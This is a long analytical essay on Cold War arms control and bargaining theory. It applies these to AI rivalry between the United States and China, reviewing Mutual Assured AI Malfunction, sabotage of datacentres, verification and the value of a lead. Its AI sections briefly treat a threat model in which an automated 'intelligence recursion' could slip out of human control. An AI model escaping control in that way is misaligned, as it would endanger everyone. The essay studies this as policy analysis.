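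START I partly supports Gray, since the deepest cuts came when relations were improving fast. But the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty, both of which mattered, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. The United States also kept to SALT II's limits through the early 1980s, when relations were hostile.

Other speakers complained about how the Soviets bargained. J.D. Crouch, a former deputy national security adviser, said that Americans had treated SALT as a seminar for educating the Soviets, who treated it as power politics, accepting each concession and then asking for more.

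Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state, cited an exchange at the Washington summit of December 1987. The American negotiator Max Kampelman opened with a generous offer, and the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev closed his folder and said it was not enough. Kampelman then offered to look for further concessions. Akhromeyev's rudeness is poor evidence of which side gained more from the talks. He had just accepted the American limit on heavy-missile warheads, according to *Negotiating Primacy*. At the same summit, the Soviets agreed to a limit on all ballistic missile warheads only 100 above the American figure.

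The sceptics have a stronger case when they say that Moscow used arms control competitively. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, recalled that the Soviets began proposing a nuclear freeze after deploying their new intermediate-range missiles and before NATO could respond. Ford still thinks arms control can be valuable when governments do it well, which he considers uncommon.

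Susan Koch, another former official, described a study of four cases in which governments broke arms control agreements. Only the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute ended well. Soviet leaders had expected Washington to detect the radar but assumed it would not insist on compliance. Washington insisted for more than six years, though Gorbachev's arrival also helped resolve the dispute. Koch acknowledged that a study of violations is bound to make treaties look bad.

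Freedman has a different objection. He told Schneider that the talks exaggerated the importance of small differences between the arsenals, when each side could destroy the other, and so produced new arguments. He sees little sign that limits on offensive weapons calmed the situation. Sokov disagrees and considers the efforts of the 1970s necessary and beneficial, because agreed limits made each side's forces more predictable to the other, though he accepts that the limits lagged behind new weapons from the beginning.

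### The hotline, rules at sea and what each side learned

Some of the most durable agreements did not limit weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline between Washington and Moscow. It carried written messages by teletype, which gave each side time to translate and think.

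The superpowers first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, Johnson used it to tell Kosygin why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the scene. Moscow might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war, so the message probably reduced the danger, though nobody can say what Moscow would have done without it. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline made this exchange faster than one by diplomatic note, but it did not make it calmer.

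The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes got in each other's way on purpose. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. It required ships watching each other to keep far enough away to avoid collisions, and it banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

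American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after the agreement. This suggests the rules helped, but relations between the two governments also improved in 1972 and may explain part of the decline. In October 1973, the rival fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war without fighting. The agreement did not settle who could sail where, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. It also did not cover submerged submarines. But because it governed how captains behaved rather than which ships they used, new types of ship did not make it obsolete.

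The arms talks taught each side something about the other. Oyos argues that SALT II's ceilings and verification rules helped military planners understand the other side's forces, and that the talks kept communication open as relations worsened. Freedman agrees that the two sides learned quite a lot, but suspects that the situation would have stabilised anyway.

They also remained ignorant of some important things. In 1979, after a decade of talks, Soviet silos were strong enough for about 300 ICBMs to survive an American first strike, according to *Negotiating Primacy*. American estimates went as high as 650. Washington also didn't know how much trouble Soviet engineers were having making their multiple warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. Nitze and his allies were warning of a Soviet first strike while Soviet planners feared an American one. The Soviet delegation could hardly have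 revealed its missiles' weaknesses to reassure the Americans.

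## When can an arms agreement survive a shift in power?

In 1979 the Soviet Union faced a common problem. The facts that would have reassured its rival would also have revealed Soviet weaknesses. Political scientists have built theories around this problem and a related one, that a government's promise is less credible if the government will soon be strong enough to break it. Judging by their models, an agreement can survive a shift in power if cheating is slow enough, and detected early enough, for the other side to respond, though faster technology makes these conditions harder to meet.

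### Why a rising power's promise is worth little

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually do better by dividing the stakes without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that rational governments may still fight because they hide or exaggerate their strength. He also argued that they may fight because of the commitment problem: a state that expects to be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, so its rival may prefer to act now.

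Suppose two countries dispute an oilfield that will earn $10 billion a year for ten years. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but from next year its chance will be 30 percent. A war would cost each side $10 billion and give the winner all the remaining revenue. Fighting now is worth $60 billion to the declining country and $20 billion to the rising one, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave the declining country $65 billion and the rising one $35 billion.

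But the rising country can hand over only $10 billion this year, so the other $55 billion has to come later. By then the rising country could expect $53 billion of the remaining $90 billion from a war, so it would never leave its rival more than $37 billion. The declining country attacks because it can count on at most $47 billion from peace.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 68 percent, it could still get about $51 billion later by threatening war. Together with this year's revenue, that is better than fighting. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the danger comes from shifts that are both large and rapid. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Weapons are another example, because limiting them changes how well each side can bargain next time.

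The theory is better at predicting when war is a danger than whether it will happen. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in the early 1960s American officials expected China to build a bomb soon and considered military action to stop it. Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb, and no one attacked. The models also imply that a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War.

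Because of the commitment problem, a side that expects to fall behind during rapid change should want a deal's benefits early, or in a form that its rival cannot easily take back. For that side, destroyed missiles are better than a promise to build fewer in ten years. The side that is temporarily ahead will try to make its lead permanent, as Kissinger tried to do with MIRVs in 1973. Brezhnev had little reason to agree, since the Soviet Union would soon have MIRVs of its own.

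The two sides can also limit the weapon that is causing the shift. This removes the reason to act before the shift happens, provided each side can tell that the other is keeping the limit.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms races waste resources just as wars do, and a government can usually prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments so seldom do this. Their model has one country that might build a new weapon and another that monitors it. In each round:

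1. The monitoring country either acts against its rival, for instance by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own, or offers a division of whatever they dispute.
2. The other country decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or refuses the offer. Refusal leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to work on the weapon. The work costs something and may succeed or fail.
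4. Success becomes public at once, and the newly armed country can demand more. If the work fails, the monitoring country may detect the attempt before the next round.

Without an agreement, the country that can arm keeps its rival's inspectors out and works on the weapon whenever that is worth the cost. Under an agreement, it gets better terms in return for restraint and loses them if its rival catches it cheating. An agreement without inspectors is possible if

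δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1;
- λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds;
- τ is the chance that the monitoring country detects work that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus, the value that an agreement saves by avoiding conflict or arming;
- k is the cost of one round of work;
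- W is what the cheating country can expect once it has the weapon;
- V is what it can expect if the agreement collapses before it has the weapon.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitoring country can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheating country will lose it. A cheating country loses the reward if its work on the weapon succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the work fails and the monitoring country detects the attempt.

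Take some invented numbers: δ = 0.95, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 6. The benefits in dispute are worth 1 per round, or 20 in total at this value of δ, so a surplus of 2 means that conflict would destroy a tenth of them. The table changes only λ and holds the other terms fixed. (This is reasonable if the alternative to an agreement is conflict, because S and V then do not depend on λ.)

| Chance λ that a round of work succeeds | Gain from cheating | Detection chance τ needed if one side can arm | Detection chance τ needed if both can |
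|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.43 | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.78 | Impossible |
| 0.4 | 2.18 | Impossible | Impossible |

When λ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the required chance of detection rises from about 0.16 to 0.43. The last column uses Coe and Vaynman's extension in which both countries can arm, and assumes that each has the same temptation and that the surplus is still 2. Because the same surplus must now keep two countries from cheating, even certain detection would not be enough at λ = 0.2.

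Those impossible cases seem to contradict one of the article's conclusions. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. But their proof assumes that rounds are very short, so little arming can happen before the monitoring country can react.

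A breakout is a move beyond the agreed limits that is fast enough to gain a serious advantage. A state's response window is the time it has to answer a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Governments may take months to notice a breakout and decide what to do about it. If a government needs more time than the response window allows, better detection alone will not protect the agreement.

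### Why inspectors can make things worse

Where spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the two countries can agree to inspections, which raise τ. Coe and Vaynman call the need for good enough detection the transparency requirement. But inspectors looking for one weapon may also learn where other weapons are, or how to attack a base. An agreement with inspectors must therefore also meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring country must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. The condition is

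1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where M is the value of conflict to the monitoring country once it has the inspectors' information. The right-hand side is everything there is to share. The left-hand side adds what the monitoring country could get by exploiting that information to what its rival could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the two add up to more than the total, no division will satisfy both.

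In the same example, suppose that before any inspections or new weapons, conflict is worth 14 to the monitoring country and 4 to its rival, and that having the weapon would raise the rival's value to 10. When λ is 0.1, the agreement can survive only if the inspectors' information raises the monitoring country's value to no more than about 15.5. When λ is 0.2, that limit falls to about 14.9. A rival that could arm quickly after expelling the inspectors needs a larger reward for keeping them, which leaves less to satisfy the monitoring country. Faster arming therefore calls for more intrusive inspections, but it also makes the agreement less able to survive what they reveal.

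### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three groups of negotiations. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence could not monitor weapons programmes reliably on its own. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and inspectors found most of the biological one only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons work.

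The same office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman are too confident that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The inspections were dangerous to Saddam largely because Washington wanted him gone, and a government with that aim might not have settled for disarmament. Saddam also planned to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

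Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspection could work, but Britain refused to allow inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that they might discover how low its stocks of war material had become. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise in the Locarno treaty to defend it against Germany.

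Similar arms proposals fared differently at different points in the Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with extensive inspections, which Moscow rejected and American officials privately did not want either. SALT I later succeeded with satellites in place of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites, though a 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union far behind.

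In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Washington later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and manufacturing. The final treaty allowed inspectors at only one Soviet missile factory. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, so the Americans devised a sensor that could tell which type was leaving the factory without revealing the SS-25's design. This is the most useful of the cases because it shows that engineers can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

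According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases were important, but it does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused, since some of those governments would have armed anyway.

### Which weapons are hardest to limit?

The INF sensor worked because a missile is a distinct object that leaves a factory through a gate. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine two properties that affect whether such checks are possible for a given technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use. The second is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the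 technology. Inspectors are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

Their dataset covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed category over time.

| | Easy to tell from civilian technology | Hard to tell from civilian technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets from 1970. Both produced agreements. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements were narrow or had intrusive inspections, and three episodes had none. |
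| **Many military or civilian uses** | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections, apart from a few imposed on defeated countries. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and recent drones. The only agreement, on biological weapons, has no verification system. |

Nuclear technology shows why an arms agreement is easier to sustain when the technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside civilian plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or air bases, and West Germany also gained from showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

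By contrast, military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets asked the United States to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. Three attempts to negotiate limits between 1978 and 1989 failed.

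Vaynman and Coe had earlier credited SALT I to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, since the Americans needed satellites to see the silos, and the pictures were useful only if the silos looked different from civilian launch pads.

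In Vaynman and Volpe's table, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They classified the episodes themselves, and the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for the two mixed categories, so both success and failure can fit it there. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful chemical weapons ban both count as strong support. The theory is easier to prove wrong when it predicts failure, which it does for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Even in that category, there may be no treaty on motor vehicles simply because nobody wanted one.

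They expect military AI to fall in that hardest category, which they call the "dead zone", because military and civilian systems will look alike and armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating how states use it, since others can observe the effects, though only after the damage is done. The dataset covers weapons and the platforms that carry them. It leaves out components, such as microprocessors, and means of production, so it provides no direct evidence on whether states could control AI through its hardware.

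### Three inspections or seven?

In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, governments argued over detection. Instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the air from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union.

American negotiators at first wanted to inspect one unidentified event in five. According to *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean 1963), Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, but American scientists thought there were many more, and Washington set a maximum of 20. By late 1962 better instruments had allowed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, to suggest about eight to ten. Soviet officials offered two or three and said that Dean had already agreed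 to three, which he denied.

In February 1963 the United States cut its demand to seven inspections, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and Moscow still offered only two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that both sides had conceded the principle, since the Americans no longer needed many inspections and the Soviets seemed to think three would not hurt them.

The difference still mattered for detection. If inspectors chose at random among 60 events, seven visits would give them about a 12 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three visits would give them 5 percent. If ten of the 60 events were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 74 percent with seven visits and 43 percent with three. The real chances would have been better, because seismologists would have picked the most suspicious events. Dean also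 argued that with only two or three visits a year, the inspectors would always want to keep one in reserve and would hardly dare to use the others.

Khrushchev's explanation fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Burr and Montford quote his later remark that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But it is less clear why he could accept three visits and not five. Kennedy was willing to consider five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

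Domestic opposition was another obstacle. Coe and Vaynman argue that such opposition mostly reflects the trade-off, since without it each side could accept enough inspection to satisfy the other's hawks. But the American Joint Chiefs also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead in weapons technology, and inspection could not have resolved that objection.

The dispute also exposes the model's assumption that both countries know the value of τ. In 1959 the Americans produced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than scientists from both sides had concluded the year before. The data turned out to be wrong, but it delayed the talks. The treaty signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors.

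### Do expiry dates help?

An agreement can also include a date for reconsidering it. Barbara Koremenos, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), explains expiry dates and planned renegotiation as a response to uncertainty. Governments may agree that a treaty is worthwhile but not know who will gain most from it. A limited duration lets them learn from experience and adjust the terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, her main example, initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

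Vaynman and Volpe cite this work to argue that uncertainty about a technology need not prevent an agreement. But the commitment problem limits how far expiry dates can help. They suit cases where either side might turn out to be the loser. If both can already see who will be stronger in five years, the declining side knows it will have to bargain from weakness when a five-year treaty expires. It might prefer a longer treaty, or none. In the oilfield example, an agreement due to be renegotiated after one year would be no use to the declining country.

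Uncertainty about the other government may also help, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes a government less sure what its rival will do. States that had cooperated informally may then want a written agreement with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. Enemies that had expected each other to cheat may try one with strong monitoring, which she calls risking.

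Suppose a government would gain 10 from an arms agreement if its rival complied. If the rival cheated, the government would lose 5 with good monitoring, which gives early warning, or 20 without it. When the government thinks cheating is 90 percent likely, even the monitored agreement has an expected value of −3.5. If the rival's new leader causes the government to lower that estimate to 60 percent, the expected value rises to +1, so the agreement is worth trying even though the government still expects its rival to cheat. Without good monitoring, the expected value at 60 percent would be −8.

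Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles at home. Three months later, the two governments signed the treaty, which included intrusive inspections. Vaynman's argument better explains why governments sign agreements than why they keep them. A change of leader can also end a treaty, as when George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty.

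### What the theories leave out

In Coe and Vaynman's model, detected cheating ends an agreement, but the superpowers were often more patient. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) points out that the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25 did not immediately end the treaties they violated, or stop Washington from negotiating new ones. It recommends building smaller punishments into treaties. The Iran nuclear deal, for example, let the other parties restore sanctions without leaving the deal. In the model, though, patience makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat who expects to keep part of the reward has less to lose.

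The theories also disagree about whether governments want to give up an advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's view, a government that believes in superiority should still prefer to get it by negotiation, because that costs less. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Laird and Packard, who expected to win a later race in missile defences, because Moscow would not have agreed in advance to lose that race.

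None of these models deals well with the value of civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided the inspection problem by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, since a complete ban would have been easy to check from outside. But the powers would also have had to give up cars, lorries and tractors. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out that loss, and they leave such agreements to future research.

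## Is there an AI balance comparable to nuclear deterrence?

From the 1960s on, American and Soviet leaders negotiated knowing that either country could destroy the other, regardless of which had more missiles. No AI system lets the United States and China threaten each other in that way. The nearest proposed equivalent is a balance of sabotage, in which each country could wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects. Both have some ability to do this, but the threat would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and would give them a weaker reason to negotiate.

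### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) named this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

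The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A country a few months ahead might use one to pull far ahead of its rivals, then develop weapons they could not counter, perhaps even a way to disarm a nuclear power. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project before either could happen, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

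*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why sabotage should be feasible for now. Companies train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most of these companies is lax. A powerful state could also cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

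Nuclear deterrence rested on second-strike capability. Under MAIM, each side threatens to attack first and needs the other's projects to stay exposed. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and describe MAIM as preemption. They hope it will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

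Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the balance stable. Governments would tell each other how they might escalate, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then strikes on datacentres, so that none of them mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build datacentres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would also allow some inspection of their projects, with help from AI systems, and might share the power to switch certain projects off.

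Finally, they would avoid hardening their projects against attack, much as the ABM Treaty left both superpowers open to retaliation. This would be harder to accept than the ABM Treaty. The superpowers gave up missile defences that many of their own experts doubted would work, while ordinary computer security works fairly well against criminals and terrorists. The same strategy calls for keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, so governments would have to secure their projects against everyone else while leaving them open to attack by each other.

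### Would the threat work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with a list of conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. The side making the threat must be able to explain that line, see when the rival crosses it, and have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The rival must also weigh its possible losses against its possible gains, and expect the losses to be larger.

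**Red lines.** Hendrycks proposes drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that developers will get there gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the researchers' work, and that no single increase will look worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI progress has no moment as unmistakable as an incoming nuclear missile.

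Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a good reply to the objection that MAIM needs an exact threshold, but it does not deal well with gradual progress. Outsiders may not notice a slow rise in the share of research that machines do, as they would notice a blackout.

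MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. SALT's negotiators made a similar choice when they counted launchers instead of warheads. MIRI's line would be easier to monitor than a recursion, but it would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that countries would find it harder to track each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. Wildeford and Delaney think companies might spread the work across many sites or hide it.

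Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects anyway, and that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence. If so, there would be time to respond. But a spy who stole a company's internal forecasts would learn only what its researchers believed, and they might be wrong.

MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries can start with espionage and work up to verification. Arms control developed roughly this way, from satellites to inspectors. But governments could count silos in satellite images from the beginning, and they cannot yet use spies to measure how close a company is to superintelligence.

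Sabotage may only delay an AI project, since a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and continued their own more slowly. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

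Sabotage is much less likely to stop a project that can run at several sites. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of disabling a datacentre, it will usually stop a project that depends on only one. If the project could continue at any one of five, the chance of disabling them all is about 33 percent. A chip blockade would work regardless of the number of sites, but it would do more harm to a future project than to one that already had its chips.

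Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had also argued, in an earlier essay, that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion. This is the best part of their reply, because a government that avoided those methods would keep its datacentres and the businesses that use them, which it might lose if it ignored the threat.

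Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same American threat as evidence that ambiguous threats deter attacks. If they do, this one should also deter Chinese attacks on American datacentres, which counts against MAIM.

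Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger point when they say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Frightened governments would consider sabotage even without a named doctrine, and agreed rules might help. But a public doctrine would also commit governments to act on doubtful evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

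Some RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr suggests that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and hardens its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. These plans borrow more from second-strike thinking than MAIM does. But while a missile silo protects a weapon meant for retaliation, a hardened datacentre could equally well protect a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as a warning sign if a rival hardened its projects and refused to negotiate.

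### How far researchers have taken the nuclear analogy

MAIM is one of many attempts to apply nuclear history to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear technology or the Cold War to make recommendations about AI. They cover four subjects:

- the early years of nuclear technology, including attempts to control it before anyone had built a bomb;
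- strategy and the risk of war, including MAIM;
- international institutions and agreements, with frequent proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants;
- safety rules within countries, with lessons from nuclear power.

Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons regularly list differences between them. AI is mostly software, private companies build it, it changes quickly, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Many therefore doubt that anyone could copy the IAEA directly. Others think governments could verify limits on AI chips about as well as they have verified nuclear limits, if they prepare the methods in advance.

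Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even though the technologies are very different. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Moscow rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. According to one study in the review, AI proposals that lock in a lead will meet the same response.

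The conclusion is reasonable, but the way works were selected made it more likely. Works qualified only if they engaged seriously with nuclear history and drew advice from it, and an author who thought the comparison worthless would have been unlikely to write such a work. Borrowing nuclear concepts can also waste effort. Much of the argument over MAIM has been about whether it resembles mutual assured destruction closely enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja now say they find that test unhelpful.

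### How much is a lead worth?

By the 1970s, a superpower that fell somewhat behind in missiles could still retaliate. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting monopoly on power, coming second would be far worse than trailing in missiles. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each side would then release a system it knew to be unsafe, because it would fear losing the race even more.

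RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest as a game between the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. To use invented numbers, suppose each country gains 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and its victim gains 1. In any single year, then, each country gains more by sabotaging, whatever its rival does.

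Repeating the game can give countries a reason to avoid sabotage. A country that starts the sabotage gains an extra 1 that year, then loses 1 in every later year because its rival retaliates. Restraint is the better choice as long as the contest is more likely than not to continue after each year. Countries have less reason to hold back if they believe a breakthrough could end the contest at any time by giving one of them a lasting monopoly. That belief therefore hinders negotiation, and it also makes the commitment problem worse.

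James Fearon, who described that problem in 1995, doubts that AI would give anyone such power over a nuclear-armed state. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that if AI could break into the computers that control a state's nuclear weapons, the state could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made an opponent's missile defences nearly perfect, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the opponent's country. A disarming first strike would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the American population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

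The Cold War supports Fearon's argument, since the American lead in warheads had lost most of its military use by 1963. But hidden nuclear devices in foreign cities would be a frightening way to restore deterrence, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore it would bring new dangers. His argument is also mainly about invasion and coercion over vital interests, so a country far ahead in AI might still gain a great deal through trade and economic growth. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish leads that reinforce themselves from leads that fade.

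Other countries might also catch up by stealing. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. In Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly points out that the Manhattan Project's secrets reached Moscow despite tight security. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended MAIM called theft a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft is at least much less likely to start a war than a missile strike is.

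Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt a monopoly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, which they think will be slower. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Similarly, an army with an excellent design for a drone swarm would still need factories, trained operators and commanders willing to use it, giving its rivals time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a monopoly harder to keep.

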